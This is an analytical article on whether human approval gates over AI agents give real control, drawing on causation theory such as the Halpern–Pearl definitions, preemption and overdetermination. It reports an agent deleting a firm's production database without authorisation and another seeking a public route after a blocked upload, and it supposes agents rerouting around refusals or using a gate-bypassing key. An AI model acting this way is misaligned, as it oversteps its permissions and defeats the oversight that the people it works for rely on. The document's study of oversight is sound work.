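# When does human approval of an AI agent's action count as control? Overdetermination, preemption and inert sign-off

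## What is an approval gate, and when does approval seem to change nothing?

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must have a person's approval before it carries out an action it has proposed. Companies put gates before deletions, payments and outgoing messages, and governments recommend them, on the assumption that the person approving controls what the agent does. That assumption depends on the causal claim that the action happened because the person approved it, which is usually clearly true. In some cases, though, the action would have gone ahead whatever the person answered, or the person would have approved anything. It is then hard to say what the approval contributed, and philosophers of causation have debated similar cases for decades.

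### How a gate works

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built on a large language model. A chatbot built on the same model can only reply to a question about an unused database, whereas an agent can search the files, use a login key and delete the database.

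The model acts on the database indirectly, by outputting a request to use a tool, such as a delete command. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, either runs the command or blocks it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. The agent then reads the result and picks its next step.

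An approval gate belongs to the harness and sits between the proposal and the execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, sets out the sequence:

1. The model requests a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. The harness records the request and does not run the tool.
2. The run pauses. The harness can store its state, so the answer may come much later.
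3. Someone approves or rejects the held request.
4. The run resumes from the stored state, and the tool runs only if the answer was yes.

An instruction in the prompt to ask before deleting anything is not a gate in this sense, because nothing stops a model that ignores it. IMDA therefore advises organisations to build safeguards for riskier actions into the system rather than rely on prompts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. It took nine seconds and a single call to the programming interface of the hosting company Railway, which required no confirmation. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put part of the blame on Railway. His account appears in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The second title comes from the agent's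 output when Crane questioned it afterwards.

Gates differ in how much they cover. Developers choose which tools need approval, and the rest run without it. IMDA suggests gates for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its scope of work. A single approval can also cover more than the request that prompted it. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, a user's approval of a shell command can apply permanently to that command or project.

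An approval gate also does not guarantee that anyone thought about the answer. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give it. The sample program in the guide prints a notice for each held request and then approves it unconditionally. This is only a stand-in for a real decision, but the software would behave exactly the same if a careful reviewer had approved every item. It is therefore useful to distinguish the sign-off, the act of approving, from any judgement behind it. IMDA tries to connect the two by suggesting that reviewers of high-risk actions write a justification before they answer.

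### Approval, veto and notice

People can also oversee an agent without a gate. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) ranks weapons by the part a human plays in an attack, and three of its five levels apply directly to software agents. At one level, the program selects a target and a human must approve the attack before it happens. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto the attack, and at the last, the program attacks with no human involvement.

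An approval gate and a veto may look alike on a screen, with a proposal and a button, but if nobody responds, a gate blocks the action and a veto lets it through. IMDA recommends that systems deny by default when the supervisor cannot be reached, which keeps a gate from becoming a weaker control. Some products mix the two. Jules, Google's coding agent, presents a plan and waits for the user to click approve, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* adds that if the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. This is close to a gate while the user is watching, but once they leave, it becomes a veto that nobody is there to use.

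Notifying a person after the fact is weaker still, since the most they can do is reverse the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of review as a common pattern, along with approval before execution and a third pattern in which the agent runs on its own until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway recovered the data and then gave customers 48 hours to undo any delete call. This may well protect customers better than a confirmation box would, but it is not an approval gate, because nobody has to agree to the deletion first.

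The gate is the only one of these arrangements that requires a person to do something before the agent can take the action, so it is the strongest evidence of control.

### Why approval counts as evidence of control

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the demand for a "human in the loop" to several older fields. The expectation that the human will prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the expectation that a human will authorise consequential actions comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Governance frameworks now call for people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions, and a logged approval is a convenient way to show that they did.

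The reasoning seems to be that the agent could not have acted without the approval, so the person could have stopped the action by withholding it. On this reasoning, whether the action happened was up to the person, so the person controlled it.

The first step is a fact about one held request. The second is a claim about everything else that might have brought about the same result, including other programs, other permissions and the agent's own next move, so it can be false even when the gate works perfectly. The third assumes that a person who could have refused was in some meaningful sense deciding. Mitchell and colleagues object that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable in practice, because people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also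 treats meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for any agent whose user is mainly an approver. Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Authorising, causing and controlling

Three relations between a person and an action are easy to run together here.

To authorise an action is to make it permitted, under a company's rules or under the law, and this need not change anything else. A manager who signs the order to delete a database has authorised the deletion even if, unknown to anyone, a disk failure destroyed the data an hour before. An agent can also be able to do something without having the authority to do it. The agent at PocketOS held an access token that let it delete production data, but by Crane's account the agent was assigned routine work in a test environment, and nobody had authorised it to delete anything in production.

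To cause an action is to help bring it about. The relevant kind of causation here is actual causation, which holds between particular events, such as one approval and the deletion it caused, and differs from the general tendency of approvals to lead to deletions. A technician who trips over a power cable and corrupts a database has caused the loss without authorising or controlling it.

Control is the hardest of the three to define. Roughly, a person controls an action when it goes the way they decide because they decide it. This can be read in three ways. The first requires that the person's decision made the difference to what happened. The second requires only that they had the power to stop the action, whether or not they had reason to use it. The third requires that their decision depended on what the agent was proposing. These readings agree in everyday cases but differ in the cases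 below.

Moral responsibility is related to control, since people seldom blame someone for what was wholly outside their power, but neither determines the other. An administrator who approves requests without reading them may have very little control over what the agent deletes and still deserve blame, because their job was to read them. If an administrator reads a request carefully but approves it because its description is false, they may deserve no blame, even though their decision led to the deletion. Organisations also assign accountability by role. IMDA divides duties among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, so several people may be accountable for a deletion that only one of them approved.

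### The running example and the but-for test

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent finds an old customer database that nobody has opened for three years and proposes to delete it. The harness holds the request. An administrator reads it and approves, and the agent deletes the database. Did the approval cause the deletion?

The usual first answer is the but-for test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, writing of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, little came of the idea until the early 1970s, when philosophers worked out what makes such "if it had not been" statements true. David Lewis then built the best-known theory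 on it in 1973. For Lewis, the statement is true if some world where neither event happens is more like the actual world than any world where only the second happens. In practice, one keeps everything before the approval the same, removes the approval, and works out what would have followed.

In the plain case, the held request runs only if it is approved. No other program is going to delete the database and nobody else has asked for its deletion, so the database would survive without the approval. The deletion therefore counterfactually depends on the approval, and by the but-for test the approval caused it.

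Passing this test shows only that the approval is one cause among many. The agent's proposal also passes, as do the engineer's decision to give the agent a delete command and even the creation of the database years earlier. In ordinary talk, people set most of these aside as background conditions. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that where people draw the line between causes and conditions depends on the circumstances and on the purpose of the enquiry. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but it may be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that deliberately excludes it. So the administrator's sign-off may pass the test and still be a minor part of the explanation.

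Whether an approval changes anything can also depend on what it is compared with. At a proper gate, the request stays blocked whether the administrator refuses or never answers. With a timer like the one in Jules, refusing and not answering lead to different outcomes, so "without the approval" could mean either one.

A negative result is even less conclusive. Lewis held that this kind of dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, so an event that fails the test might still be a cause. Four variants of the example show why this matters.

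### Four variants

In the backup case, the company also runs a clean-up job at two every morning that deletes any database unused for three years. The administrator approves at noon and the agent deletes the database before the job runs. If the administrator had refused, the job would have deleted it fourteen hours later. Philosophers call this preemption, which means that one event causes an outcome and so stops a backup that would otherwise have caused it. In their standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. The first assassin's bullet kills the dictator, but the second assassin would have killed the dictator if the first had not fired.

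In the *double authorisation case*, there is no nightly job, but the gate now accepts a yes from either the administrator or an automatic rule on how long the company keeps customer data. Both approvals arrive before the request runs. Either one alone would have let the deletion go ahead, and the database would have survived only if both had been missing. This is overdetermination, in which two events each suffice for the outcome and neither cuts the other off. If we apply the but-for test to each approval separately, neither counts as a cause of the deletion.

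In the *rerouting case*, the administrator's approval is the only one the gate accepts, and no other program is waiting to delete the database. But if the administrator refuses, the agent will look for another way to free the space and will move the database to a temporary disk that the system wipes every hour. No gate covers that move. In the backup case, the nightly job was due to run whatever the administrator did, but here the refusal triggers the second route. The administrator's answer determines only how the database is lost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real agent looking for a detour. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's coding agent tried to publish the same report on a public site, until an automated check stopped it.

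In the *rubber-stamp case*, a refusal would have saved the database, as in the plain case, so the approval passes the but-for test just as a considered one would. But the administrator has approved every request for two years without reading any of them, and would have approved this one even if it had named the live customer database. (Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, and the figure alone doesn't show how many people read them.) If the company replaced the administrator with a script that approves everything, like the loop in OpenAI's sample program, the agent would delete the same databases.

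## How does the Halpern–Pearl definition decide what caused an action?

A better test than the but-for test would agree with it in simple cases and also find the causes it misses when there is a backup or a second approval. The best-known attempt comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern of Cornell University and Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles. They defined actual causation in a 2001 conference paper, *Causes and Explanations*, and revised the definition in the 2005 journal version. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Researchers still build on the 2015 version. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause in a model.

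### A model of the gate

All three versions start from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and of equations that fix how each variable gets its value. A variable stands for something that could have gone more than one way. For the simplest approval gate, three variables are enough, and each takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- R: the agent requests the deletion
- H: the person approves
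- E: the action is carried out

The gate itself is a single equation, in which the symbol ∧ means "and":

E = R ∧ H

So E is 1 if R and H are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a computer program. The equation sets the value of E from the values of R and H, but not the reverse, so if a fault stops the deletion, the approval does not turn into a refusal.

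Halpern and Pearl divide variables into endogenous ones, whose values the model determines, and exogenous ones, whose values come from outside it. Here a single exogenous variable, U, can set both R and H. It represents everything that led the agent to make its request and the administrator to approve it. A value of U is called a context. In the context of the running example, the agent requests the deletion and the administrator approves it, so R = 1, H = 1 and therefore E = 1.

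The context also contains whatever the modeller takes for granted, such as a working harness and a power supply. Under the definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, so a modeller who leaves the power supply in the context rules it out as a cause of the deletion. The choice of variables can therefore affect which factors count as causes.

The equations must not be circular, because circular equations may have no solution or several. An agent may well ask again after a refusal, so each answer affects the next request, which in turn affects the next answer. The usual remedy is to give each round its own variables, which removes the loop. The context then determines every other value, and anyone can work them out in order.

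The equations in a Halpern–Pearl model contain general causal knowledge, such as the fact that this harness runs a held request only after approval. The definition uses that knowledge to determine which events caused this particular deletion. Halpern and Pearl give this distinction as their reply to the objection that it is circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal claims.

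### Refusal as an intervention

To find out what a refusal would have done, replace the rule for H with the constant 0 and leave everything else in the model alone. This is an intervention, written do(H=0). R keeps its value of 1, because nothing in its equation mentions H. E becomes 1 ∧ 0, which is 0, and the database survives. The same method gives the other cases:

| Setting | R | H | E |
|---|---|---|---|
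| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(H=0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| do(R=0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| do(R=0, H=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value, because an intervention can change the variable's effects but not its causes. Suppose the administrator normally refuses only when a request names a live database. Anyone who heard that the administrator had refused today would infer that today's request named one. The intervention do(H=0) changes the answer to a refusal but leaves the request as it was.

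The row for do(R=0) looks odd because the administrator approves a request that nobody made. A more realistic model would make H depend on R, so that the administrator approves only if there is a request and they are willing. Then do(R=0) would also set H to 0, while do(H=0) would still leave R at 1. E is 0 under both interventions in either model, so the simpler model is enough here.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, point out that people sometimes reason backwards when they judge causes, as in "if she had refused, the request must have been different". They offer a generalised definition that allows this. The forward-only reading still seems right for testing a gate, because the question is what the refusal itself would have changed.

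### The 2015 definition, clause by clause

Let X = x be the candidate cause, which may be one event or several events taken together. Under the 2015 definition it is an actual cause of E = 1, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and E = 1 both happened.
2. There is some other value x′ for X, and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that E would have been 0 if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept the value it actually had. In symbols, E = 0 under do(X=x′, W=w), where w is the actual value of W.
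3. X contains nothing superfluous, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

With W empty, the second condition is the but-for test. A non-empty W lets us run that test while holding some facts at their actual values, including facts that would have changed if the candidate cause had been different. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a loan decision. An applicant's gender affects their salary and how reliable the lender thinks they are, and both of these affect the decision. To see how gender affects the decision through salary alone, we change the gender while holding the lender's opinion of reliability at its actual value. Holding facts fixed in this way also lets the definition handle preemption.

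The simple gate does not need it. Take the approval first:

- The administrator approved and the deletion happened, so the first condition holds.
- Set H to 0 with W empty, and E becomes 0, so the second condition holds. Holding R at its actual value of 1 would give the same result.
- The approval is a single event, so there is nothing to remove from it, and the third condition holds.

The approval is therefore an actual cause of the deletion. By the same steps, with R in place of H, the agent's request is an actual cause too. Halpern proves more generally that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

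The third condition rules out any proposed cause that includes more than it needs. "The agent requested the deletion and the administrator approved it" meets the first two conditions, since changing both events would have saved the database. But each event also meets them on its own, so each is a separate cause of the deletion and the pair fails the third condition. The condition also excludes irrelevant details. Halpern and Pearl note that without it, lighting a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire whenever lighting the match did.

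Under this definition, a cause is a variable having a particular value, so the cause of the deletion is H = 1, not the variable H itself. If the administrator had refused the request, the same three steps would show that H = 0 caused the database to survive.

As with the but-for test, the approval is only one of several causes. The agent chose this database out of everything in the company's storage, while the administrator only approved the choice, but the two inputs play the same role in E = R ∧ H.

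### Joint causes and parts of causes

Sometimes no single event meets the second condition, but several together do. This happens at the gate when the agent makes no request, the administrator approves nothing and the database survives. Neither a request alone nor an approval alone would have deleted the database. E would have equaled 1 only if both had occurred. Under the 2015 definition, "no request and no approval" is therefore a single joint cause of the database's survival, and each half is part of a cause.

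Halpern's main example is a forest fire involving an arsonist's match and a lightning strike. If the fire needs both, the model has the same form as the gate, and the match and the lightning are each a cause. If either is enough, changing only one would not have prevented the fire, so the two together form one joint cause. Halpern considers this distinction an advantage over the older versions of the definition, which call the match and the lightning each a cause in both situations.

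The amounts matter as well. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die:

- If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company's dumping is a cause, since neither amount would have been enough without the other.
- If it takes 50, the two are a joint cause, and each is part of it.
- If it takes 80, A's dumping is the only cause. B's is not even part of one, because A's 100 kilograms would have killed the fish anyway and B's 60 would not.

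Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause in the last case, and suggests that a measure of blame could capture this better than a yes-or-no verdict on causation.

Halpern writes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition. Anyone using it to judge an approval should therefore check whether the approval is a cause by itself or an essential part of one.

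### What changed between 2001 and 2015

The versions differ in the second condition. In 2001 and 2005, Halpern and Pearl allowed the variables in W to take values they never actually had. This makes it easy to count both the match and the lightning as causes when either would have been enough, because the fire depends on the match if we suppose there was no lightning.

If W could be given any imagined values, far too many things would count as causes, so the older versions add a requirement. The outcome must still happen when the candidate cause has its actual value and W has its imagined values, and it must still happen if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values. This is meant to let the imagined changes reveal a cause's effect without bringing about the outcome themselves.

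The 2001 requirement turned out to be too weak. Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003 with two gunmen and a prisoner, and its structure carries over to a gate. Suppose the administrator approves the deletion (H = 1), but the agent crashes before it can resume (S = 0). That night a clean-up job deletes the database (C = 1). With ∨ for "or", the database is lost (L = 1) according to this equation:

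L = (H ∧ S) ∨ C

The 2001 version counts the unused approval as a cause of the loss, even though the approval did nothing and no one would call it a cause. This version lets the analyst imagine that the agent did resume and that the clean-up job did not run. In that imagined case, the loss depends on the approval, and the added requirement is met.

The 2005 version closes this gap by requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of the imagined changes are made. If the clean-up job is cancelled but the agent still crashes, the database survives despite the approval, so the approval does not count as a cause. The 2015 version gives the same result more directly. Because the clean-up job did run, the test of the approval must keep it running, and the database is lost whether or not the administrator approves.

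| Version | Values allowed for W | Match and lightning, either enough | Approval the agent never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any | Two causes | A cause |
| 2005 | Any, with a stricter check | Two causes | Not a cause |
| 2015 | Actual values only | One joint cause | Not a cause |

The 2015 version is the strictest. Halpern proves that whatever is part of a cause under it is a cause under both older versions, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the older versions, only the votes for A are causes of A's victory. But if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the two votes for B also become causes. This is because the older versions let the analyst imagine eight of A's voters switching to the third candidate, which makes the race close enough for B's voters to matter. The 2015 version does not allow this, because nobody actually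 switched.

None of this proves that the 2015 version is correct. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that one can show at most that it is useful. The 2015 version is easier to compute with than its predecessors, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the model. Woydt and colleagues found their procedure practical for random models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables, which is enough for one gate but not for an agent run with hundreds of steps.

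### A cause without control

In the simple gate, the person whose approval caused the deletion could also have prevented it, but the definition does not guarantee this. The clearest counterexamples involve someone else who reacts to what the first person does.

Halpern discusses an early problem case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If the poison is held in place and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so under every version of the definition the antidote is a cause of the survival. Yet without the bodyguard there would have been no poison to neutralise. Halpern responds by adding a ranking of how normal situations are, which he had developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, and ignoring imagined situations that are less normal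 than the actual one. A poisoning without an antidote contradicts the assassin's known habits, so it is ignored, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, constructed a case that this answer does not solve. The victim now has a glass of water and a glass of wine. The bodyguard can put an antidote in one of them. The assassin watches, then poisons the other, and the victim dies unless the poison and the antidote are in the same glass. In the actual case, the bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

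The assassin's act is a cause of the death, as it should be. But the bodyguard's act is a cause too:

- The bodyguard put the antidote in the water and the victim died.
- Hold the poison at its actual place, in the wine, and move the antidote to the wine. The victim lives.
- The bodyguard's act is a single event, so there is nothing to remove.

Triantafyllou and colleagues find this verdict counter-intuitive because the bodyguard "had no control over the final outcome". If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have seen it and poisoned the water. The plain but-for test gets this right, since the victim still dies when the antidote is moved and the assassin is allowed to respond. The counter-intuitive verdict comes from holding the assassin's choice fixed, even though that choice was a response to the bodyguard's.

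Suppose, similarly, that an administrator can lock only one of two servers, and a hostile program checks which one is locked and wipes the other. Under the 2015 definition, locking the first server is a cause of the company losing a server, even though the company would also have lost one if the administrator had locked the second.

Normality does not help here. The ranking excludes the situation where poison and antidote are in the same glass, because it is abnormal given what the assassin wants and can see. But that situation is the one that shows the assassin's act to be a cause. Excluding it gives a worse result, because the victim's death then has no cause at all.

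Triantafyllou and colleagues trace the problem to the third condition, which removes superfluous events from the cause but not from W, the variables held fixed. To count the bodyguard's act as a cause, the analyst has to hold the poisoning fixed, but the poisoning is already a cause without the antidote. If the third condition applied to the cause and W together, the combination of antidote and poison would fail it, because the poison alone is enough.

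Their repaired definition builds this in. It starts from a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. An action in that set belongs to the cause if the person who took it would have had the same information in the imagined situation. Otherwise it is only a condition that the analyst holds fixed. In the case of the two glasses, the smallest set is the poisoning alone, so the assassin's act is the only cause.

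The sorting handles a different kind of case. Suppose an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the first attempt had not been made. The victim survives only if neither attempt is made, so the but-for test applied to sets of actions gives the strange result that the poisoning at the first opportunity and the assassin's *not* poisoning at the second are jointly the cause. Under the repaired definition, the first act is the cause and the second is a condition held fixed, because without the first act the assassin would have faced a different situation at the second opportunity. The approval in the simple gate is still a cause under this definition, because the administrator would have seen the same request before refusing it.

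To see how often the problem arises, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes, and looked for the actions that caused one team not to win. In games where that team took 12 actions in total, most plays had at least 13 causes under the 2015 definition, and in most plays at least four causes failed the stricter minimality test. The players followed simple fixed rules, and the researchers assumed full knowledge of those rules and of every random draw, so the rates may be very different for real agents. But the results show that the problem also occurs outside the two-glass example.

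Lee and Bareinboim (2026) reach a similar condition from a different direction in *Productive Actual Causation*. They also require the cause and the variables held fixed to be minimal together, so that a candidate cannot "hitchhike" on other events that already cause the outcome. A variable can be held fixed only if changing the candidate cause would not have changed it. The assassin's choice of glass fails that requirement, so the antidote is not a cause under their definition either.

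Even under a repaired definition, a person can count as causing an outcome they didn't control. Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who is in a room with a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. Bob runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because Bob could have prevented it by typing the correct code. The second condition requires only that such an alternative exists, not that Bob had any way of finding it. No other variable is held fixed here, so stricter minimality makes no difference.

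Halpern and Pass consider a variant in which the answer depends on what Bob would have typed if he had stayed. They prefer its result for the 100-digit code but think the original definition does better for a one-digit code. A gate that offers only "approve" and "refuse" mostly avoids the difficulty, because the option that would stop the action is obvious. The difficulty returns if the reviewer can also edit the request. One obscure edit among millions may have prevented the harm, and under the original definition its existence is enough to make the reviewer's actual choice a cause.

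Formal work on responsibility often treats control as a separate requirement for this reason, or at least doesn't try to derive it from causation. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, lists three conditions for being responsible for an outcome: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that a different action could have avoided responsibility. Beckers formally defines the second and third but assumes the first, on the grounds that an AI system whose program runs correctly can be said to control its own actions. That assumption doesn't apply to an approval gate, where someone other than the AI agent is supposed to control the agent's action.

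## If the agent would have acted anyway, did the approval cause the action?

In the backup case, an administrator approves the deletion of a database at noon, and a nightly clean-up job would have deleted it fourteen hours later. Most people would say the approval caused the deletion and the job played no part. Under the but-for test, the approval was not a cause, because the database would have been deleted anyway. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition it was a cause, but only if we set the backup job aside, which someone asking whether the administrator was in control may not want to do.

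### Three kinds of backup

The nightly job runs independently of the gate. Other backups are closer to it, and they differ in what a refusal would achieve.

One backup is a timer that approves by default, like the one in Google's Jules. Suppose it approves any request still open after ten minutes. If a refusal cancels the timer, the timer approves only when the person doesn't answer. The person's approval then passes the but-for test, because a refusal would have saved the database. If the timer keeps running after a refusal, or the screen has no refuse button, the action goes ahead whatever the person does.

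Another possible backup is an automated reviewer that receives every request the administrator has not approved. Unlike a timer, it assesses each request, so it may be a backup for one deletion but not for the next. If it approves a deletion that the administrator refused, the company still recognises the deletion as authorised.

The agent itself can also be the backup. Suppose it holds a login key that bypasses the gate and would use the key if the administrator refused. The gate then covers only one of the agent's routes to the database. Nobody has authorised the agent to use the key this way, and the company may not know about this backup, since it appears in no settings file.

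### How the definition treats a backup

Suppose that the backup, whichever it is, works after a refusal as well as after silence. Five variables describe the case:

- H: the administrator approves
- B: a backup is ready
- G: the action runs through the gate
- T: the action runs through the backup
- E: the action is carried out

With ¬ for "not", the equations are:

G = H

T = B ∧ ¬G

E = G ∨ T

The gate route runs if the administrator approves. The backup route runs if the backup is ready and the gate route has not run. Either route is enough to produce the action. In the actual situation, the administrator approves (H = 1) and the backup is ready (B = 1).

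| Setting | H | B | G | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(H=0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(H=0, T=0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B=0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row applies the but-for test. Without the approval, G falls to 0, T rises to 1 and the action still happens, so the approval fails the test.

The 2015 definition also lets us hold T at 0 while we change H, because the backup route did not actually run. The third row shows that with no approval and no backup run, the action does not happen. The other two conditions hold as they do at the simple gate, so the approval is an actual cause.

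The same steps do not make the backup a cause. If we set B to 0, the gate route still runs and E stays at 1. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this, because G was 1, which is enough for the action. The approval and the backup's readiness are not a joint cause either. Changing both would have prevented the action, but the approval meets the conditions alone, so adding the backup is unnecessary.

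Halpern uses these equations for the best-known example in this literature, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Halpern also shows why the model needs G and T. With only E = H ∨ B, the approval and the backup play identical roles, so no definition could distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl compare the extra variables to the evidence a lawyer might use in court to show that one gunman fired the fatal shot, such as the bullet having entered from the left. At a gate, the equivalent is a log entry recording which approval released the command. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues more generally that a possible cause counts as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. A company that says its administrator, rather than its timer, caused the action should therefore be able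 to produce the log.

### Is it fair to hold the backup still?

In the third row of the table, the backup is ready and nothing has run through the gate, yet the backup does nothing. This is a strange situation, and it isn't obvious why it should tell us anything about the approval.

Halpern answers that it reflects how people argue about such cases. When they credit Suzy and not Billy, they point out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. Holding T at 0 keeps the corresponding fact about the backup fixed.

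This answer is incomplete, because the case of the antidote in the coffee has the same structure, and most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. The assassin adds poison only if there is an antidote, so with "no poison" in place of T, the equations are the same as for an approval with a backup that is always ready.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains the difference with the same ranking of normality that rules out the antidote. In ordinary preemption, the cause still counts because the situation that reveals it is more normal than what actually happened. This works well enough for two assassins, since people normally don't shoot anyone. It is less convincing for a timer, because a running timer that fails to approve has malfunctioned, and the paper assumes by default that things normally behave as their equations describe. It would be normal for nobody to have set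 the timer, but the 2015 definition doesn't allow us to consider that situation, because somebody did set it. The conclusion that the approval was a cause is therefore secure under the plain 2015 definition but less secure once normality is considered.

### Early and late preemption

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of preemption by when the main process cuts off the backup. An older, simpler theory can handle only one of them.

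In early preemption, the backup stops before the main process has finished. Suppose the approval cancels the timer at noon and the approved command waits in a queue until 12:05. David Lewis's 1973 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, counts one event as a cause of another if a series of events connects them, each depending on the one before. The queued command depends on the approval. The deletion depends on the queued command, because if the command had vanished at 12:02, the timer would already have been off and the database would have survived. So the approval is a cause of the deletion, although the deletion does not depend on it directly.

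In late preemption, the backup stops only because the main process has already produced the outcome. The nightly job, for example, starts at two as usual, but the database is already gone. Lewis's chain breaks in this case because the job would still have deleted the database that night, no matter which step between the approval and the deletion we remove.

The equations for the two kinds differ in one variable. T = B ∧ ¬H if the approval itself disables the backup, and T = B ∧ ¬G if only the completed gate route does. The 2015 definition gives the same result for both because T was actually 0 in each case.

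One alternative is to say that the job would have caused a different deletion, at two in the morning. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul that builds on this idea: a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened or would have happened later. Lewis accepts the general approach and extends it to other differences in time and manner. But he also raises the difficulty that a full stomach can slow a poison and so affect the time of death, though few people would call the victim's dinner a cause of the death.

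Timing can also fail to reveal a real cause. Halpern and Pearl imagine that Joe wanted to drink from the bottle on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw broke it and so caused his disappointment, but he would have been disappointed at the same moment if Billy's rock had broken it instead. An analyst who looks for the database at nine the next morning will likewise find it missing whether the approval or the job caused the deletion. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul give an example in which even the effect itself would have happened at the same time either way. In a gate version of their example, processing an approval slows the timer by ten seconds, and the approved deletion runs exactly when the undelayed timer would have fired. The approval then changes neither whether nor when the deletion happens, but the log would still show that the approval released the command.

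### When a human approval outranks an automatic one

In both kinds of preemption, something stops the backup. Schaffer (2000), in *Trumping Preemption*, argued that one cause can preempt another without stopping anything. In the usual example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They hear both orders, and either alone would have been enough, but they obey the senior officer whenever orders conflict. According to Schaffer and Lewis, they therefore advance because of the major's order, which trumps the sergeant's.

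A gate can work the same way. Suppose the harness collects answers from an administrator and an automatic reviewer. It follows the administrator's answer if there is one, and the automatic reviewer's otherwise. Both approve at the same time, and the deletion runs.

A model of this case must allow the administrator to approve, refuse or give no answer. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the same point about the officers. If they can only order the march or stay silent, their orders never conflict, so the model cannot represent the rule about conflicting orders.

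If the administrator can approve, refuse or stay silent, their approval passes the but-for test, since a refusal would have blocked the deletion. Had they stayed silent, the automatic approval would have let the deletion go ahead. The automatic approval fails the test because, given that the administrator approved, changing the automatic answer would have made no difference. Under the 2015 definition, it is neither a cause nor part of one.

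Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, both approvals are causes, because the deletion would depend on the automatic one if the administrator had given no answer. Halpern and Pearl defended this result, finding it natural to call both orders causes in the simplest model of the story. They said that anyone who disagrees should specify how the trumping works. If the soldiers check whether the major has spoken and, if so, ignore the sergeant, a model with a variable for the sergeant's *effective* order makes the major's order the only cause. If the soldiers instead check for a conflict and, finding none, listen to the sergeant, Halpern and Pearl would credit the sergeant. That seems to go too far, because the soldiers would have obeyed the major if he had ordered a retreat, so his order still passes the but-for test.

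Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, agrees with the 2015 verdict and reports that most people do too. Beckers's own reason is that the major's order to charge is enough whatever the sergeant shouts, while the sergeant's order is enough only given what the major does. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, argues that there is little reason to treat trumping as a kind of preemption.

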